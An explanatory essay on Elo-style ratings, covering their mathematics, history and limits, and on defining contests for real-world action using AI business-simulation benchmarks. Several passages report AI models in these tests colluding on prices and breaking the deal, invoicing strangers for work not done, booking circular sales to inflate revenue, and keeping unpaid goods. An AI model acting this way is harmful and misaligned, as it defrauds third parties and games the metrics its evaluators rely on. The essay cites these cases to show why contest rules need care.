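# Elo-Style Ratings for Real-World Action: How to Define a Relative Skill Scale and What Its Win Rates Imply

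## How Elo ratings work and what win rate a gap predicts

An Elo rating is a number that shows how skilled a competitor is relative to everyone else in the same pool. The gap between two competitors' ratings predicts how they will split the points over a long series. Equally rated competitors should take half each, and a competitor rated 200 higher than the opponent should take about three quarters. Arpad Elo, a physicist at Marquette University, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which has used it since 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970, and organisers of Go, Scrabble, tennis and football have since done the same.

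The arithmetic of Elo ratings also works outside chess. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, points out that the method fits any situation that allows a meaningful win-or-lose comparison. A person, an organisation, an AI system or a robot controller can therefore have a rating, and the general word for all of these is agent. A contest is any comparison of two agents, under stated conditions, that yields a win, a loss or a tie. Whether such a scale could measure how well an agent acts in the world, where nobody has written the rules, depends first on what the ratings mean, and that meaning comes from chess.

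### Ranking players who have never met

When every player meets every other player the same number of times, usually twice with the colours reversed, the number of games won determines their ranking. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo started from this kind of tournament in a 1928 paper (often dated 1929), published in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). Counting wins fails when players enter different events. Winning seven games out of ten against beginners may take less skill than winning three out of ten against masters, and two players with no opponents in common have no shared score to compare.

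Elo (1978) argued in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that a rating system should estimate how much stronger one competitor is than another, as well as rank them, and should start from a model of how results come about. The system he replaced, developed by Kenneth Harkness and in broad use in American chess from 1950 to 1960, had no such model. It mostly credited a player with the average rating of the opponents plus 50 points for each win in excess of losses. A player rated 2200 who won all five games against opponents averaging 1700 would be credited with 1700 + 250 = 1950, and averaging that figure into the record would lower the player's rating despite the perfect score. Elo complained of this and of the reverse case, in which a weak player gains points by losing every game.

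Others had applied probability to the problem before Elo. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of paired comparisons in which the impression each item makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the item that makes the stronger impression wins. A year later, Zermelo addressed tournaments in which some pairs meet more often than others. He gave each player an unknown strength and found the strengths that made the actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. He tested it on the New York tournament of 1924, won by the former world champion Emanuel Lasker. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to him in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the question before.

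The subject then received little attention for some 25 years. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, along with the same numerical method for solving it, apparently without having seen Zermelo's paper. Elo does not cite Zermelo either, and may not have known of him. The model, now named after Bradley and Terry, has since spread well beyond games. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists sports statistics, psychometrics and the training of AI systems on human preferences among its uses.

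### From strengths to the formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives every agent a single positive number, its strength S. The chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths together:

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

A's odds, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are then S_A / S_B. The strengths are equal if A wins half the contests, and A has three times B's strength if it wins 75%. Wise explains that nobody publishes the strengths themselves because they quickly become too large to be convenient. If each agent beats the one below it 75% of the time, the strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, while their logarithms rise by equal amounts. Bradley and Terry also recommended in 1952 that differences between the things compared be based on the logarithms of the strengths, in a passage reproduced in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*.

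An Elo rating R is such a logarithm, stretched to a convenient size. The link is S = 10^(R/400). The formula follows in three lines:

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

= 1 / (1 + S_B / S_A)

= 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Write D for the rating gap R_A − R_B, and E for the expected score, which counts a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. The result is the standard Elo formula:

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

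In odds it is simpler still. The odds in A's favour are 10^(D/400), so every 400 points multiply them by ten.

The best-known argument for making the chance of winning depend on a ratio of strengths comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about the marking of chess players in 1955, and Elo follows it in his chapter on theory. The argument starts from the assumption that odds multiply along a chain, so if A is a 3:1 favourite over B, and B is a 2:1 favourite over C, then A should be a 6:1 favourite over C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of A against C equal those of A against B plus those of B against C. If this holds whichever agent is in the middle, the log-odds for any pair must be the difference between two numbers, one for each agent, and these numbers are the ratings.

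Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect this derivation and more than a dozen others. In Jech's derivation, A and C can be compared only through their results against B. A counts as ahead of C if A beats B and B beats C, C counts as ahead if both results are reversed, and any other combination is inconclusive. The odds of A against C are then the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

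*Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, gives a more mechanical derivation, using a duel between a bowler and a batsman. If both do well on a ball, or both do badly, play continues. The duel ends when one does well and the other does badly. Suppose the bowler does well four times in five (odds of 4:1) and the batsman two times in three (2:1). The bowler wins on 0.80 × 0.33 of the balls and loses on 0.67 × 0.20, so the bowler's odds of winning the duel are 2:1, the ratio of their separate odds. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore follows from a contest made of many small exchanges, each of which either cancels out or decides the result, and does not have to be assumed.

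None of these arguments proves that real agents' odds multiply, or equivalently that their rating gaps add. This is an assumption about the agents, and results can contradict it.

Elo began with Thurstone's bell curve. He assumed that a player's performances vary around an average with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283. For a gap of 160 points, his method gives an expected score of 71.4%, and the formula above gives 71.5%. The two curves differ noticeably only at large gaps. At 600 points, the formula makes the stronger player a 32:1 favourite, while the bell curve makes it 58:1. The algebra works equally well with either curve, so choosing between them at very large gaps requires evidence. Elo worked out that matches of 100 games would be too short to tell which curve was right and that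 matches of 1,000 might be long enough, but data on such lopsided pairings did not yet exist. He conceded that the formula might fit large gaps better.

### Updating a rating after a contest

The formula turns ratings into predictions. A second rule corrects the ratings when the predictions miss:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is the step size, the number of points at stake in a single contest. Suppose an agent rated 1600 meets one rated 1800, with K set at 20 for both. The weaker agent's gap is −200, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(0.5)) = 1 / 4.16 = 0.24. If it wins, its score of 1 is 0.76 above expectation, and it gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points. Its rating rises to 1615.2 and the favourite's falls to 1784.8. If the favourite wins, which should happen about three times in four, it takes only 4.8 points from the weaker agent. A tie moves 5.2 points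 from the favourite to the weaker agent.

If the ratings are correct, the underdog gains 15.2 points in the 24% of matches it wins and loses 4.8 in the other 76%, so its rating doesn't change on average. If the ratings are wrong, the agent rated too low gains points on average, and its rating rises until the predicted win rate matches its results.

The same steps work for a whole event at once. Before the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in 1975 the Hungarian grandmaster Lajos Portisch had a rating of 2635, and his fifteen opponents averaged 2527. From that gap of 108 points Elo's table predicts 65%, or 9.75 points out of 15. Portisch scored 10.5. At K = 10 he gained 7.5 rating points. (Elo then repeats the sum opponent by opponent and gets a gain of 8.4, because the curve bends and the score against an average opponent is not quite the average of the scores.)

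K sets how much weight new results get relative to old ones. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set K at 40 for new players until they have completed 30 games, at 20 for most players below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Wise interprets K statistically. If the old rating is an estimate with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, the most probable rating after the new results is very nearly the one Elo's rule gives with K = σ² × ln(10)/400. By this formula, K = 20 suits an old rating with a standard deviation of about 59 points, and K = 40 suits one with a standard deviation of about 83.

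Elo's rule is only approximate, and the error matters when the batch of games is large. The exact answer compares the actual score with the score that the *new* rating predicts. Elo's rule uses the old rating, which is the one available for a hand calculation, so it always overshoots. Over a weekend of chess the error is negligible. Wise also tries a case closer to software testing, in which a player rated 1250 wins 65% of 400 games against opponents of the same rating, with a large K of 116. A 65% score corresponds to a 108-point gap, so the right rating is close to 1358. Applying Elo's rule to all 400 games at once gives 8210. When hundreds of results are already available, it is better to fit all the ratings together.

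FIDE long counted any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when it calculated rating changes. Its table gives an expected score of 92% at that gap, so a top player with K = 10 gained at least 0.8 points for a win, however weak the opponent. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won all 11 of his games in weaker tournaments against opponents rated no higher than 2250, and gained nine points. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that FIDE ended the allowance for players rated 2650 and above from 1 October of that year. For those players, a win at a gap of 600 points now adds 0.2 points.

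### What a gap predicts

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger agent | Expected score, stronger agent | Points for the weaker agent in 1,000 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% | 500 |
| 100 | 1.8:1 | 64% | 360 |
| 200 | 3.2:1 | 76% | 240 |
| 400 | 10:1 | 91% | 91 |
| 800 | 100:1 | 99% | 10 |
| 1200 | 1,000:1 | 99.9% | 1 |

The table follows from the formula alone, and the odds assume that no contest ends in a tie. When rating gaps are added, the corresponding odds multiply. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A is 400 above C, and the odds that A beats C are 3.16 × 3.16 = 10 to 1. Win rates neither add nor multiply in this way, since two 76% win rates combine into 91%. Equal steps in rating therefore produce unequal changes in win rate. The first 400 points raise the stronger agent's score by 41 percentage points and the next 400 by only eight, although each step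 multiplies the odds by ten. The last column is more informative near the top of the scale, where a change from 99% to 99.9% looks small but means that the weaker agent succeeds a tenth as often.

To go from results back to ratings, run the formula in reverse:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

where p is the observed score as a fraction. Suppose a newcomer scores 40% against a player rated 2400. The odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667, the logarithm of that is −0.176, and 400 times the logarithm is −70. The newcomer's results correspond to a rating of about 2330. FIDE's table gives −72 instead of −70, because it still matches the bell-curve table in Elo's book. A real match works the same way. Bobby Fischer took 12.5 points from the 20 games that he and Boris Spassky actually played for the world championship in 1972, a score of 62.5%, which puts the two men about 90 points apart on that occasion.

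A gap calculated this way is only as reliable as the record behind it. In 100 contests without ties, a 40% score has a standard error of about five percentage points from luck alone. That puts a rating estimate of 2330 in a range of roughly 2295 to 2365, and the true rating could easily lie outside it. A perfect score is worse because the odds become infinite and no finite gap fits. FIDE lists a notional 800 points for a perfect score but says the real value is indeterminate.

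### The zero and the 400

Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every chess rating would not change any prediction. FIDE describes its scale as arbitrary. Elo chose 2000 as the reference point for a strong club player because American players were already used to it, and he wanted ratings high enough that none would go negative.

The 400 is also a convention. Chess players were already grouped into classes 200 points wide, and Elo kept that width. On his bell curve, a difference of one class meant odds of 3.17:1. That is close to the square root of ten, 3.16, which Elo called a fortuitous coincidence. A formula in which 200 points multiply the odds by √10, and 400 points by ten, therefore reproduces the old classes almost exactly. Under this formula, a 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so the common shorthand of 200 points is slightly off.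 A different constant would work just as well if all the ratings were rescaled in proportion.

Elo ratings form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius. Equal differences in rating correspond to equal multiples of the odds, but ratios of ratings mean nothing, so a player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200. Ratings also can't be compared between pools whose members never meet. For example, the Buffalo notes quote an Elo-style rating of 1704 for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. The notes point out that their author's chess rating of 2372 does not mean he outranks the Bills.

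So the origin and unit of the scale are arbitrary, but the relative spacing of ratings is not. In March 2024, FIDE compressed ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range 1400 to 2000, after its statistician Jeff Sonas found that predictions had become less accurate, mainly below 2000. Players rated 1000 and 1500 moved to 1400 and 1700, which reduced the gap between them from 500 points to 300 and the stronger player's predicted score from 95% to 85%. Because ratings above 2000 stayed the same, the compression changed the relative spacing and therefore the predicted scores, which game results could prove wrong.

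### When contests end in ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, because its probabilities of A winning and B winning add up to one. Draws are common in chess, and Elo followed the tradition of counting each one as half a win and half a loss. The formula then predicts the expected score, which equals the probability of winning only when there are no ties. A score of 75% can come from winning three contests in four and losing the fourth, or from winning half and tying the rest.

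The 1974 match between Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi in Moscow shows the difference between score and win rate. Karpov was rated 70 points higher, which predicts a 60% score. He won three games, lost two and drew nineteen, so his score was 52%, while his win rate, the share of games he won, was 12.5%. By the usual method, that score corresponds to a gap of 14 points. Some theorists advised ignoring draws, as some important nineteenth-century matches did. By that method, Karpov won three of five games, or 60%, which corresponds to a gap of 70 points. Neither figure is precise with so few decisive games, but the fivefold difference between them comes entirely from the treatment of draws.

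Elo defended counting a draw as half a point on practical grounds. Modeling draws properly would require knowing how often each pair of players draws, and hardly anyone had that information. As a result, a rating gap doesn't determine the share of ties. At a 400-point gap, the weaker agent should collect 9% of the points, which could come from nine wins in a hundred contests or from eighteen ties and no wins. The second pattern is more realistic at the top of chess. According to the Buffalo notes, a typical International Master, the title below grandmaster, should expect one draw in ten games against Magnus Carlsen. It is safe to read "10:1" odds as a one-in-eleven chance of an upset only when ties are rare or impossible.

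### Why want such a scale for action in the world?

The usual alternative to a relative rating is a test with a fixed top mark, which stops separating agents once they all reach it. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* points out that a task everyone solves, or nobody solves, doesn't show who is better, and that AI systems may come to match or exceed the experts who set the questions. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) drew a similar conclusion from game-playing programs, arguing that once training against themselves has taken agents far past human level, the only real way to evaluate them is against each other. A relative scale needs no top mark, and could in principle rate a company's management, a negotiator and an AI agent together, provided that all of them had faced comparable situations. *AGI-Elo* (2025) is one attempt in this direction, rating test cases alongside the AI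 models or people who attempt them, across vision, language and action. Chess suits Elo because it has fixed rules, equal forces, undisputed results, and thousands of games between the same people. Someone building a scale for action has to supply each of these. They first have to decide what counts as a contest, how to tell who won, and whether to rate results or the single choices that led to them. They then need comparisons, a judge to decide them, a method for fitting the ratings, and some allowance for luck and for the side that started with more money or time. Finally, they have to check that a single number describes the agents at all, because a gap of 400 points means 10:1 odds only if it does.

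## Deciding what counts as a contest and a win outside games

Outside games, there are four broad ways to define a contest and its winner. Two agents can compete for the same prize. They can do the same job separately, with a judge to compare the results. An agent can face a task, which counts as the winner if the agent fails. Or each agent can pursue its own goal, with a score for how much of that goal it achieves. Each approach yields wins, losses and ties that the Elo formula can use, but the ratings describe different things.

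One example can illustrate all four. Suppose agents A and B each start with $500 and run a vending machine for a year. AI models already do something very similar in *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs. Each model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance.

### Two agents in direct conflict

In a direct conflict, one agent's gain is at least partly the other's loss, and the winner is the agent that ends up with more of what both wanted. A lawsuit is easy to score because the court rules for one side or the other. A futures contract is even easier, because whatever one trader makes, the other loses. War is harder to score because both sides can finish worse off than they began, and we may need a war aim stated in advance to tell who won.

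In the vending business contest, two agents each run a machine on the same street for the same year. Each agent sets its own prices and may undercut the other, and the agent with the larger balance on the last day wins.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that each of the three AI models ran a vending machine business alone six times, and that the three then competed in four games with their machines at the same location.

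| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned less when they had rivals nearby. Grok led Opus by $1,302 when each worked alone and trailed it by $164 in competition. Four games are far too few to show that the order changed, but it need not stay the same, because the solo year doesn't test how well a player responds to a rival's prices. A three-player game also yields three pairwise results, and the third player may have influenced each of them.

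The weakness of direct conflict is that the result depends on the position and the rivals as well as on the agent. A good lawyer with a hopeless case usually loses. Chess players offset the first-move advantage by swapping colours, and lawyers in a mock trial can swap sides, but nobody can rerun a real lawsuit that way. Rivals can also cooperate. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, a 2026 report in Vending Times, describes an earlier competition in which the models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. If A and B make such a deal, the winner may be the one that breaks it first, which is weak evidence of how well either runs a business.

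One remedy is to give every agent the same rivals. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade with six firms, each model under test runs one roaster for 90 days and is scored on the roaster's net income. A fixed background model runs the other five firms. The agent still has to negotiate and compete, but its result no longer depends on which other candidates entered.

### The same task, done separately

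When two agents do the same task separately, neither can affect the other, and the one with the better result wins. A number such as a bank balance can decide the winner, or a judge can compare the two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, uses blind judging, as Vaintrob mentions in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*.

In the vending version, A runs the machine for a year in one copy of the street and B runs it in another, with the same suppliers and customers. Whoever has the larger final balance wins. Simulations make such copies easy to produce. *E-Commerce Bench*, a 2026 test of online trading, gave each of 18 models five attempts at running a business for 365 days in one fixed world. The wording of the suppliers' messages varied between attempts, but the underlying economics did not. Real streets can't be copied this way,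 so a comparison between two real shops also includes the difference between their locations.

A contest of this kind always produces a leader, even when every agent does badly. In late 2026 Andon Labs gave three AI models five real businesses each, with $1,000 to start each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fees aside, an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three. Adding such a do-nothing agent to the pool is a simple safeguard, because its rating marks the level above which acting is better than not acting.

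Counting wins also ignores their margins. Suppose A finishes $100 behind B in three years and $8,000 ahead in a fourth. A has won 25% of the contests, which puts its rating 191 points below B's, yet it has earned $7,700 more over the four years. This is a problem if the goal is to maximize total profit, because the rating treats a $100 win and an $8,000 win as equal.

### The agent against the task

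An agent can also be rated without comparing it with another agent, by treating a task with a pass mark as its opponent. The agent wins if it passes and loses if it fails. For the vending business, the task might be to turn $500 into at least $10,000 within the year. A and B each attempt it and are rated on their own results.

Exam designers already have a model for this, called item response theory, in which an "item" is a question. The one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

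P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The one parameter is the difficulty, the only number that describes an item. To turn this into the Elo formula, only the units have to change. Multiply both numbers by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, and call the results R_agent and R_task:

θ − b = (R_agent − R_task) × ln(10) / 400

Since e^(ln(10) × x) is the same as 10^x, the formula becomes:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_task − R_agent)/400))**

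This is the Elo formula with the task's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. An agent rated 1700 should pass a task rated 1500 about 76% of the time, and it should lose more points for failing that task than for failing one rated 1900. *AGI-Elo* uses this design and matches agents only against test cases.

Ratings based on separate attempts at tasks still imply something about how A would do against B. Suppose A passes a task half the time and B passes it a third of the time. A's odds of passing are 1:1 and B's are 1:2, so A has twice B's strength, a gap of 400 × log10(2) = 120 points. If the two attempt the task independently, A alone passes in 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of cases, and B alone passes in 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The remaining half are ties, in which both pass or both fail. When exactly one passes, it is A two times out of three, as a 120-point gap predicts. But if each tie counts as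 half a win, as in chess, A's score is 58%, which corresponds to a gap of only 58 points.

The pass mark is hard to choose in this design. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. Both models would probably pass a mark of $2,000 every time and fail a mark of $50,000, so neither mark would show which model is better. Using many businesses of varying difficulty helps more than adding marks to the same year, because any agent that reaches $15,000 has also reached $10,000. Even then, the formula assumes that an extra 100 rating points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, which may not be true of real tasks.

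### Each agent against its own goal

The three designs above assume that both agents have the same goal. Many agents don't, such as a hospital and a shipping company, or two charities with different missions. To compare them, each agent can state its goal in advance. Someone then measures how much of that goal each agent achieved, and the agent that achieved the larger share wins. This design comes closest to measuring action quality, meaning how well an agent's choices serve a stated goal, given what it knew and the resources it had.

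Scoring each side by the percentage of its own goal that it reaches also rewards modest goals. Suppose A announces that it will finish the year with $20,000 and finishes with $15,000, while B announces $8,000 and reaches it exactly. B wins, 100% to 75%, although it has little more than half as much money as A.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem for AI players in a simulated 3D world. Each player had its own goal and earned a reward for every moment in which that goal was met. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal was to see the opponent and the other's was to stay out of sight. Some goals allowed far larger rewards than others, so a plain average would have given the high-reward goals too much weight. To correct for this, the researchers divided each player's result by an estimate of the best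 result available for the same goal, based on the best mixture of agents they had trained so far.

In the vending business, that means dividing by what an excellent manager could have achieved. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI research group's summary of the test, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. If A's goal is to make as much money as possible, its $15,000 now scores 24%. B can no longer win by setting a low target, but it can still choose a different kind of goal. If it aims to keep the machine stocked every day and manages 330 days out of 365, it scores 90%, but nobody knows whether that is a greater achievement than A's 24%.

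The best known result also changes whenever a better agent appears, so an agent's score can fall even if its behaviour stays the same. Stooke and colleagues described each agent by 51 percentiles of its scores across many games, and ranked one agent above another only if it did at least as well on every percentile and better on at least one. Under that rule some pairs have no winner, and an Elo-style rating would have to leave those pairs out or count them as ties.

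### What has to be fixed before a rating means anything

Whichever design the organisers choose, seven conditions decide what the rating is about. For the version in which A and B run separate copies of the business, a full contest definition could look like this:

| Condition | Setting for the vending year |
|---|---|
| Goal | Largest bank balance on the last day; unpaid invoices do not count, and fraud forfeits the contest |
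| Task distribution | One location, picked at random for both agents from a list of 200 |
| Information | The same sales records and web access; neither agent sees the other's results |
| Time | At most 4,000 steps for each agent |
| Resources | $500 and the same set of tools |
| Horizon | 365 days; unsold stock counts for nothing |
| Ties | Balances within $100 of each other; bankruptcy counts as a balance of zero |

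Choosing the goal needs the most care, because an agent can lead on one measure and trail on another. *MerchantBench*, another 2026 test with a simulated shop, reports net assets, total sales, profit margin, number of orders, fines and customer ratings for the same year. On the page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the 2026 experiment with real companies, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Tacky & Bright made none and lost $95, so the first wins on sales and the second on profit.

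Whoever sets a goal also has to specify which means are acceptable. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. If invoices counted as income, it would have had the best result of the seven. In CoffeeBench, some pairs of models with a revenue target agreed to sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both firms could book the revenue. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, which won three of its four competitive games, kept goods it had not paid for. A contest scored only on the final balance rewards such conduct unless its rules forbid it.

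The length of a contest can also decide who wins. The real businesses in Andon Labs' experiment ran for 77 hours, so an agent that spent heavily on advertising had little time to earn the money back. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and finished first. Over a year, the same caution might have put it last. Longer contests give investments time to pay off, but organisers get fewer results in the same period.

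Information includes what an agent can remember. In *YC-Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated start-up for a year, each agent sees only its last 20 turns and must keep notes on anything earlier. An agent that doesn't write down which clients have treated it badly will deal with them again. A rating from that contest therefore reflects note-taking as well as business judgment. Time limits matter less if no agent reaches them. The longest run in E-Commerce Bench took 3,599 of the 4,000 allowed turns, so the limit never ended a run.

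Contests need a rule for ties, since some results don't otherwise separate the competitors. All seven of Bottleneck Labs' models finished with no revenue, so a contest on revenue would produce 21 pairwise ties and seven equal ratings. Contests also need a rule for failed attempts. E-Commerce Bench stops an attempt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance and still includes it in the model's average. Excluding bankruptcies would have favoured agents that gamble, since only their successful attempts would count.

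A contest between agents with the same starting money is still unfair if one costs far more to run. Agents in the real world rarely start with equal resources, so the contest definition has to include what each side had, even if a later correction accounts for the difference.

### How the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking

Changing the task distribution, meaning the situations in the contest and how often each occurs, can change which agent wins more often even if the agents stay the same. Suppose A is better at making money in a quiet year, while B copes better when suppliers cheat and deliveries fail, so A beats B in 70% of quiet years and 20% of disrupted ones.

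| Share of disrupted years | A's win rate | Rating gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | +108 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −70 |

The win rate in each row is a weighted average. With 10% disrupted years, it is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%. From the first row to the last, the rating gap changes by 178 points and the ranking reverses. Both ratings are correct, but for different shares of disrupted years.

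Vaintrob gives a real example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems in several tiers. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, while Gemini 3 Pro solved about 60% and 5%. If 10% of a test's problems come from the hardest tier, Pro leads by 54.5% to 38%. If 80% do, Flash leads by 24% to 16%. Flash overtakes Pro once the hardest tier makes up more than about 57% of the test. Vaintrob argues more generally that the choice of tasks and their weights is often subjective, so a difference in scores partly reflects the decisions of whoever assembled the test.

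The most defensible choice is to sample situations as often as the agents will actually face them, because the rating then predicts how often A would beat B in ordinary use. For a vending business, past records could show how many years in ten bring serious disruption. However, this method gives rare disasters very little weight. Stooke and colleagues make a similar complaint about averages, which can hide an agent's failures if it fails only a small share of the tasks. An owner who fears bankruptcy above all might reasonably give disrupted years more weight than their frequency warrants, but the rating would then predict results for that weighted mixture rather than for a typical run of years. Publishing the results separately for each type of task lets readers apply their own weights.

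### Most action has no opponent

Of the four designs, only direct conflict has a real opponent. The other three create one by pairing independent results or by treating a task or target as a player. In *General capability*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay on measuring AI progress, Lewis (2026) argues that the comparison with chess fails when there is no real opponent. Being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it, but "the world, by and large, is PvE", gaming shorthand for player versus environment. Whether a bridge stands does not depend on how another engineer would have built it. An AI model that beats another 99.9% of the time at Codeforces, a programming competition, has odds of about 1,000:1 but is not necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

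When a win means earning more money in a year, the rating gap between two agents depends on how much luck affects their results as well as on their average earnings. Suppose two agents run vending businesses. A averages $11,000 a year, 10% more than B's $10,000, and each agent's yearly results vary by luck in a bell curve around its average. If the standard deviation is $2,000, A has the better year 64% of the time, and the rating gap is about 100 points. If it is $500, A wins 92% of the time, and the gap is about 430 points. If it is $230, A wins 99.9% of the time, and the gap is roughly 1,200 points.

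A more discerning judge widens rating gaps, just as less luck does. Lewis imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her rating in the contest for jobs will be far above Bob's. If the employer can reliably detect only differences of 50% or more, the two ratings will be much closer. The size of a rating gap therefore depends on the judge and the amount of luck in the task, as well as on the agents.

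One reply is that a rating need only predict comparisons. A gap of 1,200 points between A and B means that A should have the better year about 999 times in 1,000 under the stated conditions, and enough results could prove that prediction wrong. The gap is not meant to measure how much better A is. Lewis accepts that the strengths behind Elo ratings can form a genuine scale of winning odds. Vaintrob likewise puts Elo ratings among the measures whose units come from the activity itself, which makes them crisp but less directly tied to the quantities people care about. For some decisions, the odds are what matters. A company choosing a lawyer for a case it will either win or lose wants to know the chance of winning, and so does a bidder for a contract that only one firm can get.

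Accepting this reply means accepting that the rating cannot measure the benefit of choosing the better agent. If A charges $1,500 a year more than B and earns $1,000 more, hiring A loses the owner $500 a year on average, whether the rating gap is 100 points or 1,200. The owner needs the dollar figures to see this, and the rating omits them. Every prediction also depends on how the contest is defined, so a rating from quiet streets need not predict results on disrupted ones. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because they are closest to what people want to know. Where results already come in dollars, or in lives saved, a rating can only supplement them. A rating is more useful for work such as legal briefs and strategic plans, where a judge may be able to say which of two is better but not by how much.

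## Rating the actions themselves instead of the results

A year-long business contest yields one result, although each agent makes thousands of decisions. The alternative is to score each decision against the choice of a stronger decision-maker, then convert the average shortfall into a rating. Chess magazines have long done this informally. In a column called "Solitaire Chess", the reader picks a move at each turn of a selected game, collects points for each choice and looks up the total in a table of skill levels. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2012), describes its ratings as a scientific version of that column. Regan points out that a professional may play only 50 games in a year, a small sample, but at about 30 important decisions per game they contain 1,500 moves. Scoring moves also removes some of the luck, because a player gets no credit for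 an opponent's blunder.

### From moves to an Elo figure

In chess, the stronger decision-maker is an engine, a program that searches ahead and gives each position a value in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the value of the best move minus the value of the move played. The average loss is a rough measure of skill, but it doesn't account for the other moves available. The best move is easy to find if all the others lose a piece, and much harder if five moves look equally good. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) therefore uses the engine's values for all the reasonable moves in a position. The method has four steps.

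To value the options in each position, Regan and Haworth used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 legal moves, searching to a depth of 13 half-moves. They left out the first eight turns of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

Players make larger errors, in centipawns, when one side is already ahead. To correct for this, the method scales losses by dividing each small change in value by 1 + |x|, where x is the advantage in pawns at that point. A one-pawn loss in value from a level position then counts as ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and falling from three pawns ahead to two counts as ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

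**Predict the choice.** Let δ be the scaled loss of a move, and p₀ the chance that the player picks the best move. The chance p of picking the other move is

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

p = p₀^(1/y)

and p₀ takes whatever value makes the chances of all the moves add up to one. The parameter s is the player's sensitivity, and a smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences. The parameter c is consistency, and a larger c means that the player avoids bad moves more reliably. Suppose a level position offers only two moves, one of which loses a pawn. With the values fitted to players rated 2700, the model predicts that they will choose the losing move 11% of the time. For players rated 1600, it predicts 21%.

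Regan and Haworth fitted the parameters s and c to games in which both players' ratings were close to the same round number, such as 2400. Nearly every rating level had at least 5,000 moves. They searched for the values that best reproduced how often those players chose the engine's first choice, its second choice, and so on.

| Elo rating, games of 2006–2009 | Sensitivity s | Consistency c | Engine's first move played | Average scaled error |
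|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The measures follow the ratings closely, with small exceptions (players rated 1900 did slightly worse than those rated 1800). Small differences per move add up over a game. The top and bottom rows are 1,100 points apart, which means odds of about 560:1 in a game, but the stronger players picked the engine's top choice only 13 percentage points more often.

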